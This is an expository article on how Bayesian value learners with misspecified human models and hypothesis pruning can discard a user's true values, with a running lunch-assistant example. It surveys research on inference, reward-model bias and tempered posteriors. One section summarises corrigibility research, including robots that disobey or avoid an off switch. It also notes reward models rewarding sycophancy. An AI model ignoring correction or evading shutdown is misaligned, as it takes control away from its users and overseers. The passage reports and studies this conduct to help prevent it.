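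Ville's inequality doesn't apply because the odds no longer form a supermartingale. With a 1% threshold, the assistant removes "health" before "taste" in roughly a third of runs. With the same list and threshold, this happens about 60 times as often as it does for a user who follows the 80% rule.

Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of discarding "health", but getting that risk down to 1% would take a threshold of roughly one in 100 trillion. The designer would need to know the 60% rate to calculate that figure, and a designer who knew the rate could add it to the list instead. For the fair coin, no threshold above zero is low enough, because the walk eventually reaches any lead, and each hypothesis has an even chance of being the one removed.

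### When even the closest hypothesis loses

If an agent has a short list of hypotheses, never deletes any, and makes independent observations, it comes to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth, unless there is a tie. If the list is infinite, the agent may never favour the closest hypothesis, even if it deletes nothing. Statisticians call this failure inconsistency, and it has more than one cause.

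Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found that updating can be inconsistent even when the list of hypotheses covers the truth. Their lists are infinite-dimensional, meaning that no fixed, finite set of numbers can specify every hypothesis. The prior has to spread its probability over an enormous space, and it can leave too little near the truth for the posterior ever to concentrate there. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for a true hypothesis with a prior above zero, because in these cases the exact truth has a prior of zero. Grünwald and van Ommen write in their *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* that making the evidence count for less doesn't help, but that a better prior does, and that many common priors already avoid the problem.

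Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed in 2007 that inconsistency can also arise because every hypothesis on the list is wrong. Their proof uses an artificial classification problem with an infinite list of hypotheses. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the posterior keeps most of its probability on bad hypotheses forever, although the most probable one keeps changing.

The lunch example suggests how this can happen. With the thrifty user, the average odds against "health" grow 128-fold in ten lunches, although in a typical run the odds shift towards "health". With only one rival, the typical run is the better guide. But if there are an enormous number of rivals, and each happens to fit different observations well, their combined odds will be close to the average. A few rivals that have fitted very well by chance can then outweigh the closest hypothesis, and by the time they lose their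 lead, others may have fitted just as well by chance.

### Half the data exactly right

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the shorter published version of their paper, looked for the same failure in linear regression, a standard method for predicting a number from several inputs. Their learner considered 51 models, which used the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 inputs. Every model assumed that the number to be predicted, Y, was a weighted sum of its inputs plus bell-curve noise with the same variance everywhere. Each hypothesis was one of these models with specific weights and a specific variance. The prior favoured models with few inputs, but an equal prior on all the models gave indistinguishable results.

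In the simulated data, Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. In a control experiment, the noise had a variance of 1/40 everywhere, as the models assumed. In the main experiment, each data point depended on a coin toss. On heads, Y and all the inputs were zero. On tails, the inputs were random and the noise had a variance of 1/20, so the average variance was still 1/40.

About half the data points were zero in every variable, and these fit the true formula with no error. The models were wrong only in assuming that the noise was the same everywhere. The closest hypothesis used four inputs with the correct weights and a variance of 1/40. No other hypothesis on the list predicted Y better, and its predicted average error was correct.

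In the control experiment, ordinary Bayesian updating did very well. In the main experiment, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs and gave them weights far from correct. Averaged over the first 100 observations, the squared error was roughly 0.075, about three times the closest hypothesis's error of roughly 0.025. The posterior was also overconfident, since it implied smaller errors than the learner made. These results are averages over 30 runs.

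The posterior eventually recovered, but only with a very large amount of data. When the researchers raised the maximum number of inputs to 100, recovery took much longer, whereas the extra models made almost no difference in the control experiment. They infer that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many models, though they couldn't simulate that case and didn't prove it.

Another version fitted polynomials of up to degree 50 to data whose true curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points were exactly at the origin, on that line. After 100 points, the posterior's average curve still wiggled well away from the line.

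The failure also appeared when the learner had just one model with all 50 inputs. Other common ways of choosing a model, including forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. Adding a little noise to the perfect points reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One widely recommended prior worked well when half the points were perfect but failed when slightly more of them were.

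### Good predictions from bad hypotheses

This happens because a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single one. For example, an equal mixture of the 40% and 60% hypotheses about the coin correctly gives heads a probability of 50%, although both hypotheses are wrong. The posterior for the coin soon drifts away from an equal mixture, but in the regression problem it kept a useful mixture for much longer.

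Each regression hypothesis has to use one noise level for all the data, but the posterior's combined prediction, which averages over the hypotheses, can be much more certain in some places than in others. In the polynomial version, it was very certain near zero, where half the data lay, and less certain elsewhere. It gained more log-likelihood at the perfect points than it lost at the others, so it predicted better than the closest hypothesis, even though each of the hypotheses it averaged predicted much worse.

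Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a better log-likelihood corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one run, the mixture's advantage after about 90 observations was so large that its probability would have been below one in ten trillion if the models and prior had been right.

A 1998 result by the statistician Andrew Barron explains why Bayes' rule doesn't correct this. If observations are independent and there is enough prior probability near the closest hypothesis, the combined prediction's log-likelihood, averaged over time, is almost as good as that hypothesis's or better. The result covers only the combined prediction, so the individual hypotheses can be poor. Ordinary updating therefore works for a learner that only needs good probabilities for the next observation, but a learner that needs the right curve, or a person's actual values, can't rely on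 the hypotheses the posterior favours.

This particularly affects agents that prune heavily, because they may keep the bad hypotheses and lose the mixture that made them useful. Grünwald and van Ommen also scored predictions from one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. By the same log-likelihood measure, these predictions were terrible for about the first 100 observations, while the full mixture predicted better than the closest hypothesis.

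The failure can't occur if the list contains every mixture of its hypotheses, since no mixture could then beat the best hypothesis on the list. For regression, that would mean allowing the noise to follow any mixture of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Their remedy, SafeBayes, gives the evidence less weight.

### How common the failure is

Jewson writes that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis are almost never exactly true, so it is normal for a list of hypotheses to leave out the true one. It is much less clear how often this lets bad hypotheses win. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own experiment "evilly chosen". In the 2014 version of their paper, they say they don't know whether such situations occur in practice, and that someone who looked at their data would probably have chosen a better model.

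The 2017 version cites a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who found the same kind of overfitting in two real data sets, daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London. The noise in both appeared to vary along the curve, as it did in the simulations. These results show that the failure can happen outside a simulation, but they give little indication of how common it is.

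With a finite number of regression models, the posterior recovered because the learner still had the closest hypothesis when the evidence came to favour it. During the first hundred observations, most of the posterior was on models with too many inputs, so a learner that pruned then could have deleted the four-input model before the evidence favoured it.

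## How a wrong model of people eliminates the right values

An agent that learns what people want can reject the right values even if it gave them a high prior. The agent uses evidence to test each hypothesis about values together with a model of people, so an error in that model can lead it to reject the values too.

### A health-minded user who gives in to cake

Suppose the assistant again starts with "health" and "taste" at 0.5 each, and assumes that a health-minded user picks salad 80% of the time and a taste-minded user 30%. This user values health but is often tempted, and picks salad only 40% of the time.

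Each cake adds 1.25 to the log-odds of "taste" and each salad subtracts 0.98, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.36, per lunch. The probability of "health" falls below 1% after about 13 lunches on average. An assistant that prunes at 1% removes "health" before "taste" in about 95% of runs, and from then on it recommends cake to someone who is trying to eat less of it. The lunches give little evidence of the mistake, because its model predicts about four salads in 13 lunches from a user who chooses by taste, and this user chooses about five.

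Even a threshold of one in 100,000 only postpones the removal to about the 32nd lunch. Giving each lunch less weight would also postpone it, but the agent would still remove the same hypothesis.

The obvious repair is to add the true hypothesis, "health, but tempted", which predicts salad 40% of the time. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, a 1% threshold then has at most a 3% chance of ever removing it. But its odds against "taste" grow very slowly, because "taste" predicts salad 30% of the time, which is close to 40%. A salad multiplies those odds by 4/3 and a cake by 6/7, for an average gain of 0.023 in log-odds per lunch. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 200 lunches. After 50 lunches, "taste" is still ahead for about 24% of such users, and an agent that kept only its leading hypothesis at that point would get their values wrong.

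Making the human model noisier is not enough. Under Boltzmann rationality, a user who prefers salad picks it at least half the time, whatever the value of β. If the assistant estimated β along with the values, it could lower the salad rate predicted by "health" to 50% but no further, while "taste" could match the user's 40% exactly. The assistant would still come to favour "taste", though the odds would take about 230 lunches to reach 99 to 1. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 theorem that covers this case. With unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality reliably leads to the right behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other, which the tempted user does not do.

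### Opposite values that predict the same lunches

Under a fourth hypothesis, "taste, but dieting", the user really wants cake but picks salad 40% of the time to stick to a diet they don't care about. This hypothesis gives every sequence of lunches the same probability as "health, but tempted" does, so the odds between the two stay at their prior value however long the assistant watches. Yet they call for opposite recommendations, because the salads are the lapses under "taste, but dieting", rather than the cakes.

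The assistant might be able to separate them by asking for orders in the morning, when no cake is in sight and a tempted user would presumably choose salad more often. But dieters also tend to be most disciplined in the morning. To learn anything from the new orders, the assistant must assume how each kind of person behaves before lunch, and that assumption is another part of the human model.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even a learner that knows what the person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, because one possible planner ignores the reward function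 and outputs exactly that behaviour.

The natural reply is that such a planner is a cheat, and that a preference for simple explanations would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it wouldn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- a person who wants nothing and behaves this way regardless
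- a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do
- a perfectly anti-rational person who wants to avoid doing exactly what they do

They also show that any sensible pair of planner and reward function has an opposite of nearly equal length. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols. A simplicity prior therefore can't distinguish a person who wants health and pursues it imperfectly from one who wants to be ill and fails in a way that produces the same behaviour.

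Someone could rig a programming language to make the sensible pair the shortest, so the theorems require a language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are full of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

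If a sensible pairing of a model of people with a set of values takes much longer to describe than an absurd one, a simplicity prior gives it a far smaller probability. Both pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, so observing more behaviour can't close the gap. Any workable pruning threshold would remove the sensible pair and keep the absurd one.

People work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a learner needs some of these built in. They don't think it needs many.

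Schwarzer and colleagues try to use data to supply the missing assumption. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind it, and the network learns to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, without an explicit human model. With enough data, this provably does as well as any method can, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of biased behaviour. To train the lunch assistant this way, though, somebody would have to collect the lunches of many people whose values were already known. Labelling one of those people "health, but tempted" requires the same judgement that the assistant couldn't make.

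### Simulated people with known biases

Nobody can look up a real person's true reward function, so it is hard to measure how often a wrong human model misleads a learner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people instead in *Human irrationality*, altering one part of the standard equation for planning ahead at a time. One simulated person overestimated their control over events, another expected good luck, and others were short-sighted or cared only about the best moment of an experience.

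Each person acted in small random worlds with ten states and two actions. The learner considered 64 possible reward functions and used exact Bayesian inference to update on up to 30 of the person's actions. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of its final probability for the true reward function, so lower is better.

When the person had a systematic bias, a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. A worse log loss means that the evidence lowered the probability of the true reward function on average. These learners didn't delete any hypotheses, but in a learner that did, the same updates would on average have moved the true reward function towards the pruning threshold.

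In one example, a person in a grid world walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes the person saw both rewards concludes that the small one must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

In the same experiments, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another still did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

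Biased behaviour can also reveal more about values than rational behaviour does, if the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers that planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so observing them reduced the learner's log loss only from 1.386 to 1.383. Drivers that planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much weight their reward function gave to speed, and observing them reduced the log loss to 0.690. The learner must know the bias precisely to get this benefit. All the drivers were programs, so the result was not tested on people.

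### Options the person never had

A human model also includes an assumption about which options the person had. Suppose the user picks salad 80% of the time when it is available, but on half the days the canteen sells out before they arrive, so they eat salad at 40% of lunches. An assistant that doesn't know about the shortage sees the same record as before and eliminates "health" just as quickly, although this user is no more tempted than the original one.

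*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Researchers tested five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the options a robot assumed they had, with 24 trials of each kind. In four simulated grids containing lava, the person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and long journeys. The researchers compared the reward the robot then received with the reward it would have received if its assumption had been correct.

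The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most mistakes about the options did no harm. The average loss was 0.23 or less for four of the five kinds. For the fifth, it was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7. In this kind, only the robot considered the best route, and the person also considered routes that the robot didn't. In a typical bad case, the person had only poor routes and chose the least bad one. That route was the longest of those the robot considered and crossed the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava. A few disasters like this heavily affect the average, and 24 trials are too few to tell how common they are.

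A more realistic bias also hurt the robot's performance. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal", the robot's loss was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options. That may be good advice on average, but it doesn't help the lunch assistant, which assumes the user had an option they didn't have.

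### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. An error in β is fairly harmless if the person really is Boltzmann-rational. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot using the best-fitting reward function will then choose the same actions as it would with the right β. The wrong β scales the robot's estimates of all the person's preferences by the same factor, which doesn't change what they like best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bound on how far such a person falls short of the behaviour that the learner assumes. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 100 times larger for a person who is twice as consistent as assumed than for one who is 10% more consistent.

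This tolerance of a wrong β depends on the agent having the rescaled reward function among its hypotheses. Milli and colleagues found that a wrong β can change the actions of a robot that averages over a posterior, because the prior keeps its reward estimate from fully rescaling. An agent that has pruned its list to a few reward functions may not have the rescaled one.

Other errors are more dangerous. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward function. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one gives good results by the standards of the other. If the learner is wrong about the person's discount rate (how much less a reward counts when it comes later) or about how the person's actions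 affect the world, then however small the mistake, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. At that distance, the two reward functions have almost nothing to do with each other.

Very different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives a bonus for entering a room and subtracts slightly more for leaving it a step later. If the difference exactly offsets the person's discounting, the two cancel and don't affect the person's behaviour. If the learner assumes a slightly different discount rate, they don't fully cancel in its model. The remainder grows with the bonus, which can be arbitrarily large, and the learner has to explain why the person doesn't respond to it.

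These are worst cases, and some are more worrying than others. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the person's observed behaviour can lead to completely wrong reward functions under any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. But they point out that their proof uses only people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and that such people are probably rare.

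Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too start with a bad case. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. For any set of observations of continuous actions, and any error above zero, they can construct a person whose behaviour stays within that error of the model in every situation, but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

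The construction changes how likely the person is to choose exactly the actions that appear in the data. In the illustration, a person with one particular extreme preference is a billion times more likely to choose an action from a very narrow range than a person without it. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the action the learner observed happens to lie inside it. Only someone with the correct human model would recognise that action as overwhelming evidence of the extreme preference. Real people are unlikely to be biased in exactly the actions that a learner observes.

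Their positive result requires behaviour to be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got even better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × KL divergence of the human model from the person's behaviour

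where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. If the human model improves, the limit on the error in the reward falls in proportion.

The researchers checked this on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true human. They then moved the learner's human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

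This evidence is encouraging but limited. The reward had only one unknown number, and the human model improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which researchers studying real human behaviour can't arrange. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when the condition holds, and that the squared difference between two reward functions' parameters can be small even when optimising them leads to very different behaviour.

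The bound can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence when the learner is wrong only about the discount rate. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 200. In the lunch example, a KL divergence of only 0.38 from the tempted user's behaviour was enough to eliminate the assistant's "health" hypothesis in 13 lunches.

When the list of hypotheses is short, a better human model may not change the final answer until it is nearly right. Suppose the designers lower the assistant's estimate for a health-minded user from 80% to 60%. Even after this large improvement, "taste" is still the closest hypothesis, and "health" still falls below 1%, though after about 79 lunches instead of 13. "Health" becomes the closest hypothesis only when the estimate drops to about 50%. The assistant's model therefore doesn't have to include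 the exact strength of the temptation, in line with what Chan and colleagues found, but it does have to reflect that temptation is common.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. They usually train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual model of how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model, which applies Boltzmann rationality to pairs. Training produces a single network instead of eliminating hypotheses from a list, so the following studies show only which values a wrong model of people favours.

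If three in four people prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one, a reward model fitted to their choices at β = 1 scores the wrong answer higher by ln 3 (about 1.1). More choices of the same kind only make this estimate more precise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests a remedy on this kind of data. It uses questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, 205 in one set and about 30,000 in another, with generated preferences that favour the biased answer three times out of four. A second language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the method lowered β for the choices judged likely to. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

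Reducing β for a choice makes it weaker evidence but never evidence for the opposite. The method works because the judge discounts mainly the biased choices, which leaves the correct minority to decide the outcome. In the lunch example, "health" would win if the judge discounted the cakes as temptation, but "taste" would win if it discounted the salads as dieting. In the experiment, the researchers knew the right answers and used some of them to calibrate the judge and tune the method, but nobody has a set of known right answers for a person's values.

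Existing reward models, which developers use to predict human preferences, have systematic errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of answers that differed in little besides one feature, such as length, and reports that the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of these comparisons. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. These studies don't establish how much of the error comes from the Bradley-Terry model and how much from the training data or the networks.

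In theory, the Bradley-Terry model can get the direction of a preference wrong on its own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in which people prefer the fourth to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the fourth. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The answers are split into two pairs. The log-odds of people's choices, averaged over all comparisons between the pairs, favour the first pair, but the best-fitting scores give the second pair the higher average. The numbers were chosen to produce this reversal, so the example shows only that it is possible.

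Combining different people's choices creates another identification problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that choices between pairs of answers can't reveal the hidden types of people in a group, however many choices are collected. Rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The assistant has the same problem with "health, but tempted" and "taste, but dieting", because more data of the same kind won't help it tell them apart.

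### When the agent stops accepting correction

A user who gets the wrong lunch can tell the assistant to order something else. Whether this works depends on how sure the assistant is about what the user wants. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot lets a person switch it off because it is uncertain what the person wants and treats the person's decision as information about that.

Suppose, as before, that salad is worth 1 to a health-minded user and cake 0, while cake is worth 1 to a taste-minded user and salad 0.4. The assistant should then order salad if the probability of "health" is above 37.5%. Suppose also that a health-minded user is nine times as likely as a taste-minded one to say "order salad today". If "health" is at 10%, the assistant would order cake without the instruction, but the instruction raises "health" to 50% and it orders salad. If "health" is at 1%, the instruction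 raises it only to 8% and the assistant still orders cake. A second instruction would raise it to 45%, and the assistant would order salad. If the assistant has pruned "health", no number of instructions will change what it orders.

Some disobedience is useful when the agent's model is right. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that uses the orders to infer what the person wants can do better than one that follows them all. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, and eventually obeyed only the orders that were best for the person.

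When the robot's model left out some things the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and the person was sometimes better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra things the person didn't care about obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than the fully obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model, whereas pruning makes the model simpler.

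*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can ignore instructions even while it is uncertain about a person's values. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on those values. In one out of ten robots, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. This loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average score would be negative.

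Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no benefit in stopping. Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, since it assumes that the robot has the correct posterior. Carey's robot fails because the two hypotheses it still considers possible imply the same action. A pruning agent can fail in the same way even if it keeps many plausible hypotheses, as long as it has discarded every hypothesis that would have supported the user's instruction.

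*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as whether this sort of deference is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues hold that an agent that obeys less as it learns is working as intended. Carey replies that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent's values being right.

Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the off switch. In the example, this raises the average result to 0.9 per game, but the losses return if the robot finds a way to avoid the switch. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it.

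A more recent proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that no single reward function can secure every form of deference in all the environments it considers. It instead gives the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority and ranks deference to people above the task, so the agent's beliefs about what the user values can't outweigh an instruction to stop.

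With deference built in like this, the lunch assistant would order salad whenever the user told it to. But if it had already pruned "health", it would learn nothing from the instruction and would recommend cake again the next day.

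## Slower updating with tempered posteriors

An assistant that drew its conclusions more slowly would keep "health" on its list for longer, and the user would have more time to correct it. Tempering slows the updating by raising every likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior of *h* = (prior of *h* × (likelihood of *h*)^η) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood^η over all hypotheses on the list)

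At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent never learns. Values in between give the evidence less weight. At η = 0.5, each lunch moves the log-odds half as far as usual, so four lunches count as two. After salad, salad, cake, salad, the odds for "health" are √5.4 ≈ 2.3 to 1 instead of the ordinary 5.4 to 1, and the posterior for "health" is 0.70 instead of 0.84. Jewson describes the ordinary posterior as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. An η below 1 shifts that compromise towards the prior.

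Sometimes the discount is exactly right. For the user who eats the same dish all week, ordinary updating made the assistant's range for the salad rate too narrow by a factor of √5. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) explain in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* that, in large samples, tempering leaves the centre of the posterior where it was and divides its variance by η. Setting η to 1/5 therefore gives the range the right width.

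### What the discount protects

When no hypothesis is true, the guarantee doesn't extend to the closest one, because a rival's average likelihood ratio against it can exceed 1. A small enough η can restore the guarantee.

Take the tempted user, who values health but picks salad only 40% of the time. "Taste" is the closest hypothesis, and the average ratio of "health" to "taste" is 0.4 × 8/3 + 0.6 × 2/7, or 1.24. With tempering, the average becomes

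0.4 × (8/3)^η + 0.6 × (2/7)^η

This is 0.97 at η = 0.5 and reaches 1 near η = 0.59. For any η up to that value, the tempered odds against "taste" don't rise on average, so the same supermartingale argument applies. An assistant that uses η = 0.5 and prunes at 1% has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping "taste", compared with about 5% under ordinary updating.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe one way to see why this works. The tempered posterior on the old list is identical to an ordinary posterior on a new, imaginary list, in which the closest hypothesis matches the true source exactly. For the tempted user at η = 0.5, the new version of "taste" predicts salad 40% of the time, which is correct. The new version of "health" gives salad 65%, cake 32%, and the remaining 3% to some dish that the user never orders.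 The problem is realizable under the new list. Nobody could write that list down without already knowing the 40%, but the assistant doesn't need to, because tempering the old list gives the same posterior.

*Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) calls the requirement the η-central condition. In the form that de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, give for probability models, it says that for every rival on the list,

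average of (likelihood of the rival ÷ likelihood of the closest hypothesis)^η ≤ 1

where the average is over the true source of the data. If the truth is on the list, the condition holds for every η up to 1. If it isn't, the limit depends on how the list is wrong, and it can even be above 1. For a user who picks salad 95% of the time, "health" is the closest hypothesis and the condition holds up to about η = 2.3, because this user produces even fewer misleading cakes than "health" expects.

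### When a small enough η exists

For small η, the ratio raised to the power η is close to 1 plus η times the log of the ratio. The average log of the ratio is negative for any rival that is further from the truth than the closest hypothesis, so the average of the powered ratio falls below 1 as η rises from zero. At larger values of η, occasional observations that strongly favour the rival start to dominate this average, which may climb back above 1. Each rival therefore has its own limit on η. With a finite list and bounded likelihood ratios, the designer could in principle use the smallest of these limits, which is still above zero.

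The largest η that works may be very small, though. For the thrifty user, who picks salad 60% of the time, "health" is only slightly closer than "taste", and the limit is about 0.14. At that η, an assistant that prunes at 1% would take about 375 lunches on average to drop "taste", compared with a little over 50 under ordinary updating. If two hypotheses are equally close, like the 40% and 60% hypotheses about a fair coin, no η above zero works. With η at 0.5, heads or tails has to lead by 23 flips instead of 12 before the agent drops a hypothesis, which takes 529 flips on average instead of 144, but chance still determines which hypothesis survives.

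Sometimes no η is safe for an infinite list of hypotheses, even when one hypothesis is strictly the closest. Suppose the thrifty user's assistant also considers salad rates of 36%, 37%, 37.3% and so on, approaching the rate of about 37.4% that would predict this user exactly as well as "health" does. The limit on η is 0.03 for the 36% hypothesis and 0.008 for the 37% one, and it keeps falling towards zero.

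Unbounded likelihood ratios can cause the same failure with a single rival. If observations can be arbitrarily large and extreme values are common enough, the average of the ratio can be infinite for every η above zero. De Heide and colleagues prove that, for a large family of regression models, some positive η works if extreme values are exponentially rare. Yes-or-no outcomes always meet that requirement.

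Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, use the condition to bound how far the tempered posterior is, on average, from the closest hypothesis. The bound holds for any η strictly below the limit. It becomes useless as η approaches the limit, while the part of it that measures the complexity of the list can only grow as η shrinks. Even someone who knew the limit would therefore have to decide how far below it to set η.

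### The closest predictor still wins

For the tempted user, tempering protects the wrong values, "taste", because they are the closest predictor. It only delays the loss of "health", whose posterior at η = 0.5 falls below 1% after about 26 lunches on average instead of 13.

Tempering does guard well against bad luck. After three opening cakes from a user who follows the 80% rule, Occam's window with C = 20 drops "health" under ordinary updating. At η = 0.5 the odds against it are only 6.5 to 1, so the window keeps it and would drop it only after five opening cakes. About one such user in 3,000 opens with five cakes, compared with one in 125 who opens with three.

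A lower threshold would have done the same. With equal priors, the tempered odds between two hypotheses are the ordinary odds raised to the power η, so Occam's window with C = 20 at η = 0.5 removes exactly the hypotheses that it removes with C = 400 at η = 1. Unlike a lower threshold, tempering also flattens the posterior over the surviving hypotheses, which affects how the agent acts.

Tempering affects how easily the user can correct the assistant. After 13 lunches with the tempted user, ordinary updating puts "health" at about 1%, so a single instruction to order salad doesn't change what the assistant orders. At η = 0.5, "health" is still at 9%, and the same instruction raises it to 47%, above the 37.5% at which the assistant switches to salad. This works only if the assistant gives the instruction full weight. If it discounts the instruction along with the lunches, "health" reaches only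 23% and the user gets cake again. A designer who wants tempering to keep an agent correctable would have to decide which evidence to discount, which requires another assumption about people.

The discount also slows correct conclusions. For a user who follows the 80% rule, the assistant needs about 17 lunches instead of nine to reach odds of 99 to 1 for "health". If the list includes "health, but tempted", which is the truth about the tempted user, its odds against "taste" take about 400 lunches to reach 99 to 1 instead of 200. The delay is longer when the right hypothesis is hard to distinguish from a wrong one, because each observation then provides less evidence.

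### SafeBayes

Computing the limit on η requires knowing the true source of the data, so researchers have looked for ways to choose η from the observations. Grünwald and van Ommen first consider trying several values and keeping the one whose posterior best predicted each new observation. In their regressions, this method tends to choose an η close to 1, the value for ordinary updating. Ordinary updating had failed there because a mixture of bad hypotheses predicted better than the best single hypothesis, and the method selects η by how well such mixtures predict.

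SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, tests the hypotheses individually. It works through the data in order for each candidate η:

1. It computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
2. It calculates the log loss of each hypothesis on the next observation, which is minus the log of the probability that the hypothesis gave it.
3. It averages these losses, weighting each hypothesis by its tempered posterior, and adds the result to a running total.

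SafeBayes chooses the η with the lowest total. It differs from the obvious method only in taking the logarithm before averaging instead of after.

For the fair coin, an equal mixture of the 40% and 60% hypotheses has a log loss of 0.693 per flip, while a hypothesis drawn at random from it loses 0.714 on average. The gap is small unless the posterior is spread over hypotheses that make different predictions. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only by combining hypotheses that predict poorly on their own.

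SafeBayes did well in the regressions where ordinary updating had failed. In the polynomial version, it chose an η of about 0.4, and the fitted curve stayed close to the true flat line. In the main experiment, the zeros carried little information, so a good method should need about twice as much data as it would if the model were right, and SafeBayes needed about that much. It quickly settled on the correct four inputs, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it.

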